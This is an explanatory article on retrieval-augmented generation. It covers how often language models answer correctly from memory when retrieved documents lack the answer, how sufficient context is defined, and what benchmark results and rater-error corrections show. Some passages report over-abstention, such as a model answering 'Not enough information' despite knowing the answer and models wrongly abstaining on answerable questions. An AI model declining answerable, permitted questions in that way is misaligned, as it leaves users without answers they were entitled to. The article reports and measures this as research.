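# Correct answers from a language model's memory when the retrieved documents are insufficient

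## What does it mean to answer from memory when the documents fall short?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for documents and gives them, with the question, to a language model, which writes the answer. The documents, which may be web pages, contracts, customer records or source code, are called the context. The method suits questions about recent events or private files that were not in the model's training data, and it lets readers check the answer against the documents.

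Sometimes the search fails to find the right page, or the collection doesn't contain it. The model can still answer, often correctly, because it also learned facts during training. Researchers call this knowledge parametric memory because it is stored in the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Memory fallback means answering from parametric memory when the context does not contain the answer.

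### Two sources of facts

The name RAG comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system had a retriever and a generator. The retriever turned the question into a vector (a list of numbers), compared it with the vectors of 21 million hundred-word chunks of Wikipedia, and kept the five or ten closest matches. The generator, a language model with 400 million parameters called BART, read the question joined to a retrieved passage and produced an answer word by word. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages $z$:

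$$p(y|x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z|x)\, p_\theta(y|x,z)$$

Here $p_\eta$ is the weight the retriever gives to a passage $z$, and $p_\theta$ is the generator's probability of writing the answer $y$ after reading that passage. The probability $p_\theta$ depends on two sources of facts, the passage and the generator's parameters $\theta$. The formula does not require the generator to take $y$ from $z$.

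Later systems often drop the joint training. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) describes a simple version that searches Wikipedia with an off-the-shelf tool and pastes the result next to the question. In agents, which alternate between reasoning and using tools, the model runs its own searches, reads the results and may search again. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) warns that such retrieval does not automatically ground the answer, because the results can be stale, irrelevant or incomplete.

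Parametric memory is a by-product of learning to predict text. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, studied T5, which learns by restoring words blanked out of sentences. Having the fact in its weights helps the model fill the gaps in a sentence about Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882. They then trained T5 to answer questions without any documents and named the task closed-book question answering, after the exam. A closed-book answer is the one a model gives without documents. On Natural Questions, a set of real web queries, the version with 11 billion parameters scored 32.6%, against 25.9% for one with 220 million, which matched some systems of the day that searched Wikipedia first. Roberts and colleagues noted the drawback that nobody can look up where in the weights a given fact came from.

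*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) confirms that such facts come from the training text by testing models trained on anonymised text. A three-billion-parameter model trained this way had a closed-book accuracy of 3.8% on LAMA, a test of factual recall, compared with 40.3% for the same design trained on ordinary text.

The first RAG system already fell back on memory. On Natural Questions, Lewis and colleagues found that it answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. A system that can only copy spans from its documents would score zero on those questions. They also found that the system could use both sources within a single phrase. When it wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, one passage strongly influenced the start of the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but the passages stopped mattering after the first word. BART on its own could complete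 the title given only "The Sun", so the system had apparently started the title from the passage and finished it from its weights.

### When the context is sufficient

Retrieved documents fall short when they lack the information needed to answer the question, even if they are relevant to it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server cannot find the page is relevant but doesn't help answer the question, while a passage that places room 404 at CERN is enough to answer it.

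*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question as having sufficient context if and only if it has a plausible answer given the information in the context. A plausible answer is roughly one of the right kind, so the answer to a question about someone's birthplace must be a place. A context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

Because the definition does not refer to the correct answer, a running system can apply the test to live questions, which have no answer key. For the same reason, a sufficient context may support a wrong answer. If a document clearly states the wrong birthplace, the context is still sufficient.

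When a question takes several steps, a model is allowed to combine facts in the context but not to add a missing one. If the context includes only the fact that Bob's mother was born in New York, it does not establish where Bob was born. The context becomes sufficient if it also states that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Similarly, an ambiguous statement is sufficient only if the rest of the context resolves the ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about taking the train from Paris to Marseille would establish that it is France.

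Asking whether a context is sufficient differs from asking whether it entails a particular answer. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual test for entailment, which is whether an ordinary listener would agree that "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is a source and *s* is a statement. That test requires a statement to check, whereas sufficiency can be judged from the question and the context alone. A context that entails the reference answer is sufficient, but a sufficient context may not entail the reference answer. For example, if the reference answer concerns one person and the retrieved page describes another with the same name, the page can answer the question without entailing the reference answer.

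Joren and colleagues found a gap between entailment and sufficiency on 115 hard examples that people had labelled. An entailment model with access to the reference answers was right in 94% of the cases it marked as sufficient, but it missed more than a quarter of the contexts that people judged sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which saw only the question and context, agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. *SURE-RAG* (2026) uses "sufficiency" differently, to mean a check of a given answer against the whole set of retrieved passages. That is closer to entailment, so figures for "insufficient" evidence from different papers may not measure the same thing.

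The original paper's definition of sufficient context leaves out the model's memory, but its introduction describes an ideal system that answers correctly when the context is enough in combination with parametric knowledge. If the context lacks a fact that the model has memorized, it can be insufficient under the definition but still enough for the ideal system to answer. This is common, as the leading models in the study were right on 35–62% of questions with insufficient context.

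### Truth, support and source use

People often use words like "grounded" or "faithful" without distinguishing whether an answer is true, whether the context supports it, and whether the context produced it. Each question needs different evidence. To find out whether an answer is true, we check it against the world. To find out whether the context supports it, we compare the two, and the answer is grounded if it follows from the context, whatever the model used to produce it. Source use, meaning which source causally produced the answer, depends on what happened inside the model.

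*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question "What is the capital of Germany?" The table extends this example with an almanac from when Bonn was the West German capital, and an article about Munich.

| The context contains | The model answers | True? | Supported? | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence naming Berlin as the capital | Berlin | Yes | Yes | Context, memory or both |
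| Only a remark about Berlin's night-life | Berlin | Yes | No | Memory, perhaps prompted by the name |
| The old almanac, naming Bonn | Bonn | No | Yes | Context |
| The old almanac, naming Bonn | Berlin | Yes | No, the context contradicts it | Memory |
| An article on Munich's beer halls | Munich | No | No | A guess or a misreading |

The night-life case is memory fallback, and its answer is correct but unsupported. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels such claims "ungrounded", meaning that they may well be true but the retrieved passages do not support them, and uses "refuted" for claims that the passages contradict. In the almanac case, the context is sufficient by the definition above, and a model that follows that context gives an answer that is grounded but wrong.

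When a retrieved passage and the model's memory disagree, the answer shows which one the model used. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) tested this by replacing the answer in a passage with another name. One altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan, rather than Germany, in 1917. If a model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War, it was drawing on memory. Models trained on Natural Questions reverted to the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and models trained on a set of news questions did so in up to 75%. The paper describes the passage and the model's memory as having an "ambiguous and opaque division of labour".

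The top row of the table is much harder to interpret. The document names Berlin, and the model would have said Berlin anyway, so the output and its citation are the same whether the model read the answer or recalled it. Asking again without the document doesn't settle the question, because a closed-book answer of "Berlin" shows only that memory was enough, not what the model relied on when it had the document. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tested methods that trace an answer back to parts of the context, and found that they fail when the context overlaps with information stored in the model's weights. This matters little for the capital of Germany, but when somebody corrects a document, a system that had been answering from memory may keep giving the old answer.

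Nor does holding a fact in memory mean that a model will use it. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports on a system whose model had instructions to answer only from the context. Without documents, the model correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team; with retrieved documents that missed the point, it replied "Not enough information". Given three true but off-topic passages, it abstained in all 147 runs, although its closed-book accuracy was 83.7%. (The closed-book runs necessarily used a different instruction, so the comparison is not exact.)

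A correct answer when the retrieved documents are insufficient suggests that the model used its memory but doesn't prove it, because the model could have guessed correctly. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026), which tests models on matched pairs of sufficient and insufficient contexts, therefore treats such answers as only a potential sign of memory.

### Origins in summarisation research

The distinction between whether a statement is true and whether its source supports it is older than most RAG systems. It comes from research on automatic summaries, where the source is a single article. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to judge one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They called a summary faithful if the article supported all of it, and called any unsupported material a hallucination. A hallucination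 was intrinsic if it misrepresented information in the article and extrinsic if it added new information. It could still be true. For example, one article about the London mayoral race never gave the year of the election, and a model's summary correctly added "2016".

The systems rarely made true additions of this kind. The best system produced faithful summaries 26.9% of the time, and counting those that were unfaithful but true raised the figure only to 34.7%. Over 90% of its hallucinations were wrong. But journalists routinely add background when they write an introductory line, and 76.9% of their own summaries contained unsupported material, which was presumably true. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus on whether to tolerate such additions, but they favoured them when they are factual and improve the summary.

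In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) labelled 2,838 names, dates and numbers in summaries by BART. They found that 15.5% were absent from the article but true, and 14.8% were absent and false or unverifiable. In one case the article mentioned "Mr Juncker" and the summary called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, an addition most readers would welcome. Just over half of the absent items were true, so a lack of support in the article is a poor indicator that an item is false. This is compatible with the earlier 90% figure, because that study judged whole summaries, while this one judged single items from a different model.

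It is not always clear whether a document supports a claim. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) discuss an article in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus wears a green jacket, and a summary in which he wins the Masters. The article supports the summary only for readers who know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket. Ding and colleagues created a class called Out-Dependent for sentences that follow from the document only when combined with outside knowledge. About 9% of the 2,044 sentences they labelled fell into it. Rashkin and colleagues had encountered the same difficulty with a source that lists the running times of three films. It supports a total for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that those three films make up the trilogy.

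Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, later formalized the distinction for question answering. Their faithfulness criterion flags an answer if the reference does not support every claim in it. Their correctness criterion flags an answer only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific falsehood. If a correct answer adds a true detail that is missing from the reference, the faithfulness criterion flags it but the correctness criterion does not.

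Summarisation research mostly set aside the question of whether a model used its source, since a reader can judge whether a sentence is true and supported without knowing how it was produced. For RAG, Wallat and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a citation is faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) argues that the standard measures of attribution, which test for support, give no information about where an answer came from.

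## How often are models right without sufficient documents, and why?

Joren and colleagues found that models answered correctly 35–62% of the time with insufficient context. Memory probably accounts for most of these correct answers, and reasoning, lucky guesses and labelling mistakes for the rest. Later experiments found much lower rates for obscure questions and for models that readily decline to answer.

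### The Sufficient Context study

The researchers used 452 questions from FreshQA and 500 each from MuSiQue and HotpotQA. FreshQA covers facts that change over time and lists web pages that should support each answer. HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, and some of its questions take several steps to answer. MuSiQue combines two to four simple questions into one and comes with 20 text snippets for each combined question. The models saw the listed pages for FreshQA, the supplied snippets for MuSiQue and five retrieved passages for HotpotQA, up to 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

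The researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 115 hand-labelled cases, then used it to rate every context. It classified 22.6% of the FreshQA contexts, 55.4% of the MuSiQue contexts and about 56% of the HotpotQA contexts as insufficient. Raising the limit to 10,000 tokens made almost no difference.

Each model was instructed to answer the questions using only the search results. A language model then compared each answer with the reference answer and marked it correct, wrong or an abstention. The table gives the percentage of answers marked correct when the context was insufficient, followed in brackets by the percentage when it was sufficient.

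| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.1 (89.1) | 61.4 (83.4) | 59.5 (71.9) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.2 (89.1) | 49.5 (83.4) | 49.4 (67.5) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.3 (73.1) | 40.4 (74.0) | 38.3 (66.7) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.9 (27.5) | 10.1 (23.3) | 37.9 (64.1) |

The paper summarises the results for the three larger models as 35–62%, which is slightly above the range in its detailed figures. Gemma 2, a smaller open model, did much worse on FreshQA and MuSiQue, but it also failed on most questions in those datasets that had sufficient context.

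The results depend on how answers are scored. With insufficient context, the larger models scored only 20–46% when a response had to contain the exact reference answer. That check is too strict, since it rejects "Jerry Buss" where the reference is "Gerald Hatten Buss", and "August 13, 1896" where the reference puts the day first. The judge's figures are probably more accurate.

For the 115 hand-labelled cases, the paper also reports how often the models answered wrongly or abstained. People judged the context insufficient in 52 of these cases, and the models responded to those 52 as follows (in percent).

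| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |

These correct-answer rates are far below those on the three benchmarks. The researchers chose the 115 cases to be hard and to depend on the context, and the sample is small (9.6% is five questions). GPT-4o was the only model with more right answers than wrong. The models abstained less on the benchmarks. When the context there was insufficient, they tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on multi-step questions. Claude abstained more than GPT-4o and Gemini, which partly explains why it had fewer correct answers.

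The models answered more often when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, because many of the documents contained the answer. But Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context, so even insufficient documents may make a model more likely to answer.

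### Recall, inference, luck and labelling error

Joren and colleagues read through the correct answers with insufficient context and described eight types, two of which involve recall. In one, the model can answer correctly without any documents. In the other, the documents supply some of the steps and the model remembers the rest. For example, one question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles, so the model must recall the role.

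Two more types involve inference. An example of the first is the question of who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. According to the context, this is a video game and Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse in cartoons, so the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. An example of the second is the question of how many cyclists have won all three of the women's equivalents of the Grand Tours in one year. The model must cross-reference lists of races and winners, year by year. If those lists are complete, the context is sufficient despite its label, because the definition allows a model to combine facts. The rater may have failed to follow a long chain of reasoning, in which case this example belongs with the labelling errors.

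A model can answer three types of question correctly by luck. It has an even chance on a yes/no question, such as whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year. It also has a fair chance when the question offers a short list of answers, such as which of the bands Chvrches and Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie has more members. The third type is an ambiguous question, where the model has to guess what the questioner meant. For example, one question asks for the spouse of "a cast member" of *King of the Mountain*, a film with many cast members.

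The last type is labelling error. Either the rater calls a sufficient context insufficient, or the judge marks a wrong answer as correct.

The types overlap, since a model may remember the answer to a yes/no question, and the paper doesn't count how many answers fall into each. The researchers believed that closed-book knowledge explains most of the 35–62%. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) separates luck from recall for 2,250 questions about 800 public PDF documents. Models answered 9–15% of the questions correctly without seeing any document. The paper attributes about 3 percentage points to chance on questions with two possible answers, and the rest to the documents being in the models' training data.

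### Setting aside what the model already knew

Joren and colleagues excluded the questions that a model could answer closed-book and report that models still gave correct answers in many cases with insufficient context. They give no figure for how many, but the result suggests that memory is not the whole explanation.

The HotpotQA results allow a rough estimate of how many of these correct answers come from memory. GPT-4o answered 48.0% of all the HotpotQA questions correctly closed-book (without documents), and 59.5% of those with insufficient context when it had the documents. If its closed-book accuracy was the same on the insufficient-context questions, and it kept all those correct answers when it saw the documents, then memory accounts for 48 of the 59.5 percentage points and other explanations for about 12. If the documents led it to drop some correct answers, other explanations account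 for more.

The filter also misses some answers that come from memory. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every FreshQA question closed-book, so the filter would remove nothing on that benchmark, even if Gemini had memorized many of the answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes how a model can store a fact yet fail to recall it from the question alone. A retrieved page that mentions a related name might provide the missing cue. The model can also infer an answer it never stored from other facts it remembers. For example, it might infer that the band Oasis played at the Boardwalk from knowing that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.

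Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues reported a similar finding earlier, in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023). They gave passages from Google search to Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and used a small entailment model to check whether the passages supported its answers. From each question set, they then read 25 cases in which retrieval had led to a correct answer despite a low entailment score. In about half of these cases, the entailment model had failed to recognize that the passage supported the answer. In at least a third of the remaining cases, Llama 2's answer or its breakdown of the question was right but did not follow directly from the passage.

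That comes to about four cases in 25. Joren and colleagues cite the study as finding a "large fraction" of such cases, but the sample is only large enough to show that they occur. Half of the apparent examples were the checker's mistakes, which shows how much a weak checker can exaggerate the effect.

A stricter test found almost nothing left. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, used only questions that a model had already answered wrongly closed-book. In the smaller of their experiments, five models received passages on the right topic that did not contain the answer. Across nine questions, with repetitions, one response in 180 was correct. (In half of the runs the conversation also contained a wrong answer, put forward as a tentative guess.)

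The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies used different kinds of questions and passages. Pagadala and colleagues took their questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark in which a model must identify something obscure from several clues, so a lucky guess is unlikely. Their passages also left out the answer. In the 2024 study, an insufficient context could still contain the right name without establishing that it was the answer. Of the 115 hand-labelled contexts, 13% of those that contained the reference answer were insufficient. Choosing the right name from a few in the context is much easier for a model than producing it without seeing it.

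### How much rater error adds

Rater errors inflate the measured rate of correct answers without sufficient context, because the rater labels some sufficient contexts "insufficient" and a model can read the answer in them. On the hand-labelled cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a recall of 0.935, meaning that it recognised 93.5% of the sufficient contexts, and a precision of 0.935, meaning that 93.5% of its "sufficient" labels were right. Suppose a rater with the same recall and precision labels the contexts for 1,000 questions, of which 500 have sufficient context. On average, it recognises 467.5 of the 500 and misses 32.5. It labels 467.5 / 0.935 = 500 contexts "sufficient" and the other 500 "insufficient", and 32.5 of those labelled "insufficient", or 6.5%, are really sufficient.

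A model might answer 80% of these mislabelled cases correctly, which is close to what GPT-4o and Gemini achieved on MuSiQue with sufficient context. That gives 26 correct answers, or 5.2 percentage points of the measured rate. If $p$ is the model's true accuracy with insufficient context, the measured rate $m$ is

$$m = 0.935\,p + 0.065 \times 0.80$$

A measured rate of 50% therefore corresponds to a true rate of about 48%. The correction is smaller than 5 points because the model would have answered some of the cases correctly that the mislabelled ones replaced. Rater error of this size cannot explain the larger models' results. It matters much more when the measured rate is low, since a measured 10% would correspond to a true rate of only about 5%.

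The calculation assumes that the rater is as reliable on the benchmarks as on the 115 test cases, where it made eight mistakes. It could well do worse on long chains of facts like the one about the cyclists. If its recall fell to 0.80 and its precision stayed the same, 17.5% of the "insufficient" contexts would really be sufficient. Those contexts would account for 14 points of a measured rate of 50%, and the true rate would be about 44%.

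### Newer models

Studies of newer models have mostly used different questions and definitions of missing evidence, so their figures cannot be combined with those from 2024 to show a trend. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It tested six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, on BrowseComp questions. Without tools, the models found the right answer in at least one of four attempts on 26.1% of questions on average. The models then searched a collection from which every document supporting the answer had been removed. The average fell to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5, which had scored highest without tools, fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

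Closed-book accuracy can greatly overstate how often a model will be right when its search fails. *LiveBrowseComp* suggests that some of the remaining documents, which resembled the right ones, led the models away from answers they had in memory.

The loss is smaller with ordinary retrieval. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), models answering multi-step scientific questions lost an average of 6.7% of their correct closed-book answers when they used retrieval. The system in *In RAG We Trust?*, which obeyed its instruction to answer only from the context, was about six percentage points less accurate with ordinary retrieved passages than with none. The models in the 2024 study had a similar instruction but often answered from memory anyway, so the instruction alone doesn't determine how often models do this.

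Newer models still answer many easier questions correctly without good documents. *DeepStress* (2026) gave search agents documents in which the relevant facts were always false, but the agents still answered many HotpotQA questions correctly. The paper concludes that nobody should use HotpotQA to evaluate search agents without also measuring closed-book accuracy. Closed-book accuracy differs considerably between models. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), without retrieval, a DeepSeek model exactly matched the reference answer on 36.65% of 3,869 benchmark questions, and Qwen3-32B did so on 18.58%.

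*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) used expert judgments to measure how much of the necessary content models covered in longer answers. When the retrieved passages lacked that content, GPT-4o's answers still covered 62.1% of it, compared with 64.2% when the model had no passages. Llama 3.1's coverage fell further, from 51.3% without passages to 44.8% with insufficient ones.

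Documents can also fall short by being too general. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tested small open models on which disease a drug treats, offering five candidate diseases and a sixth option for "not enough information". When the pages discussed the drug but named neither the disease nor its family, the models were right 12–31% of the time. When the pages named only the broader family, such as hyperlipidemia where the answer was familial hyperlipidemia, the models were right 24–37% of the time but also made more mistakes. For Qwen2.5 14B, correct answers rose from 11.9% to 24.2% and wrong answers from 2.5% to 17.2%, and the model abstained on the rest.

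Rayeed and colleagues tested whether the family name was responsible by editing pages that did name the disease. The abstention rate was 17.4 percentage points lower when they replaced the disease's name with its family's name than when they deleted the sentence containing it. Many of the correct answers seem to have depended on the list of options, where random guessing would get 20% right. When the researchers asked 120 questions without options, no model named the exact disease from a page that gave only the family.

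Much of the variation between models comes from how readily they abstain. In a larger experiment by Pagadala and colleagues, most conversations included a wrong suggested answer. When the passages were on topic but lacked the answer, Nemotron 3 Nano abstained in 0.6% of its responses and Gemma 4 in 57.8%. The newest commercial models differ just as widely. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right option was on the list, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time and the Claude models 36.1–48.5%. Replacing the right option with a wrong one raised abstention by about 11 percentage points for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, but the other six models showed no statistically reliable change. This test removed an answer option rather than a document, but it suggests that a model's general willingness to answer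 can matter more than whether a right answer is available.

Such caution can also lead a model to abstain when the documents are sufficient. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly abstained on 25.9% of questions for which it had enough information, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Well-known and obscure subjects

Models remember more about subjects that appear often in their training text. *ADAM* (2025) tested this with questions about people's lives. Without retrieval, GPT-4 answered about 65% of questions correctly for the least-known people and over 90% for the best-known. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the figures were about 20% and 50–60%.

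Not every model recalls more about subjects that are better documented. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted subjects into three bands by how many statements the database Wikidata has about them. DeepSeek V3.2 recalled 35% of the reference facts in the lowest band, 37% in the middle one and 47% in the highest. Llama 4 Scout recalled about 9% in all three.

Models are rarely right from memory about facts that are both recent and obscure. The benchmark in *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions, each of which depends on a little-reported fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Every model answered fewer than 2% of them correctly closed-book.

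Search also tends to fail on obscure subjects. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that vector-based retrievers have particular trouble finding pages about rare people and things. A missing document is therefore more likely to concern a subject the model knows little about, so experiments that remove documents about well-known subjects will overstate how often memory makes up for a failed search in everyday use.

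## How do models answer multi-step questions when some of the facts are missing?

Some questions require a model to answer another question first. *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) gives models the worked example "When was Neville A. Stanton's employer founded?" One document says that Stanton, a professor of human factors, works at the University of Southampton. Another gives the university's founding year, 1862. Researchers call such questions multi-hop, and the university the bridge entity, because it is the answer to one step and the subject of the next.

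If the search finds only one of the two documents, the model can still answer by bridging, which means recalling, inferring or guessing the missing step.

### Routes to an answer

If the search finds the page about Stanton but not the one about the university, the model can read "University of Southampton" in the context and recall 1862. It could also wrongly recall 1952, the year the university received its royal charter. If the search finds only the university's page, the model has to recall where Stanton works before it can read the year from the page. That is probably harder, because models remember less about individual professors than about large universities.

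The model may instead infer the missing step. A retrieved conference programme might list Stanton with a Southampton address, which suggests the employer without stating it. Other inferences need only general knowledge. In an example from *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), one document says that Dambar Shah was the father of Krishna Shah, and another says that Krishna Shah was the father of Rudra Shah. Neither mentions a grandchild, but a model that has learned the word's meaning can identify Rudra Shah as Dambar Shah's grandchild. Gu and colleagues call this domain-general knowledge, as opposed to factual knowledge about particular people, places and things. The documents in this example contain all the factual knowledge needed, so it would be odd to call them insufficient.

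Guessing works best when few answers are plausible. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, discusses an incomplete sentence that a model must finish by naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The wording shows that the answer is a country, so a model that picks a common one, the United States, will be right. Picking a common answer would rarely produce the correct founding year of a university.

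Finally, the model may recall the whole answer without taking either step. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) writes a two-step question as

$$e_2 = r_1(r_0(e_0))$$

In the Stanton example, $e_0$ is Stanton, $r_0$ means "employer of", $r_1$ means "founding year of", and $e_2$ is 1862. A model can look up $r_0$ and then $r_1$, or it can have stored a direct link from $e_0$ to $e_2$, which researchers call a shortcut. Yang and colleagues point out that "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" may have appeared together in the training text. A model could then connect them without working out her birth year or where the Games took place.

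All these routes can produce the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model took. A model that bridges a gap may also have detected it. *IterCOMP* (2026) gave models the answers to either all the steps of a question or only the earlier ones, and asked whether the question was answerable. GPT-4o correctly rejected 97.8% of the incomplete sets, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rejected 87.1%. They were less accurate on the complete sets, recognising 74.0% and 63.9% respectively. Gaps are easier to spot in a list of answers than in pages of retrieved text, but when a model like these answers despite a missing step, it may well be able to identify the gap if asked.

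### The fact-grounding gap

*Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) measured how often the retrieved passages lack the fact that a step needs. The study used 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, the benchmark of combined questions described earlier, which lists the steps behind each question. GPT-4.1-mini broke each question into parts and retrieved three passages for each part. For each of the benchmark's steps, the same model then judged whether all the passages retrieved so far, taken together, answered that step, without seeing the expected answer.

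The judge found 49.1% of the 6,404 steps answerable. The share fell steeply along the chain.

| Step | Number of steps judged | Answerable from the passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,417 | 68.5% |
| 2 | 2,417 | 43.7% |
| 3 | 1,165 | 30.7% |
| 4 | 405 | 18.5% |

Later steps are harder because they involve people or things that the system identifies only along the way. For example, it cannot search for a university's founding year until it has identified the university.

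For some steps, the search found the passage that the benchmark lists, but the judge could not find the needed fact in it. Mo and colleagues call this the fact-grounding gap and report it for 27.3% of steps, compared with 30.7% where the listed passage was missing. The 27.3% figure depends heavily on how they count a passage as retrieved. By a stricter count in the same paper, only 598 steps, or about 9%, had the right passage without the fact.

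Retrieving extra passages raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on steps where the right passage had been missing, but did not improve it on steps where the passage was present but lacked the fact. The researchers then checked the rest of the collection for passages that contained the answer's wording. In 97.7% of the MuSiQue cases, none of these passages stated the needed fact either. If that check is right, a system that answers such a question correctly has to bridge or take a shortcut, however good its search is.

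Mo and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the judge's decisions and used it to flag steps whose fact was missing. The table shows accuracy by number of flagged steps. The last column is the number of questions multiplied by the accuracy.

| Flagged steps | Questions | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 556 | 68.7% | 382 |
| 1 | 868 | 52.9% | 459 |
| 2 | 690 | 44.9% | 310 |
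| 3 | 255 | 38.8% | 99 |
| 4 | 47 | 8.5% | 4 |

Of the system's 1,254 correct answers, 872 (about 70%) were to questions with at least one flagged step. Accuracy on those questions was 47%. The decline down the table is partly due to question length, because only a four-step question can have four flagged steps, and longer questions are harder anyway.

### Why the 70% does not prove recall

The classifier makes mistakes. It flagged 3,201 steps, while the judge found 3,259 unanswerable, and the two disagreed on 20.6% of all steps, or about 1,319. If $T$ is the number of flags that match the judge's decision, then

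$$(3201 - T) + (3259 - T) = 1319$$

This gives a $T$ of about 2,570, so about 630 flags, or one in five, were false. One likely cause is that the classifier read at most 1,500 characters of the question and passages, while GPT-4.1-mini had all the passages.

A single false flag is enough to put a question among the 872. But 413 of all the correct answers, about a third, were to questions with two or more flagged steps, so one false flag can't explain them. Some of those questions may have had two false flags, but most probably had at least one flag that was right.

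The judge was also slightly too strict. People who checked 200 of its decisions disagreed with 16, and in 12 of those the judge had called an answerable step unanswerable. It considered only the passages retrieved up to each step, so a fact missing at step one could have been retrieved later, before the model gave its final answer.

When a fact was actually missing, the model may have inferred it, guessed it or taken a shortcut. Mo and colleagues do not report a closed-book run with the same model and questions, which would help show how much memory contributed.

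The closest substitute is *PAR²-RAG* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested larger models without documents on 500 questions from MuSiQue and 500 from 2WikiMultihopQA, another multi-step benchmark built on Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and instruction | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, answering directly | 20.4 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4.1, writing out its reasoning | 33.8 | 72.4 |
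| o3, answering directly | 42.8 | 79.4 |
| o3, writing out its reasoning | 44.0 | 80.4 |

(OpenAI's o3 reasons before it answers even without an instruction to do so, which probably explains why the instruction made little difference.)

MuSiQue's questions were meant to be unanswerable without the documents, but models now answer a large share of them from memory or by guessing. GPT-4.1-mini is smaller than GPT-4.1, so its closed-book score would probably be lower. Even that score would not limit what memory can contribute, because a model that cannot answer a whole question closed-book may still know the one fact that the documents omit. A more informative control would be to ask the model each missing step by itself, without documents. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* compares each model's performance with no documents, with all the right documents and with its own searches, but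 on whole questions.

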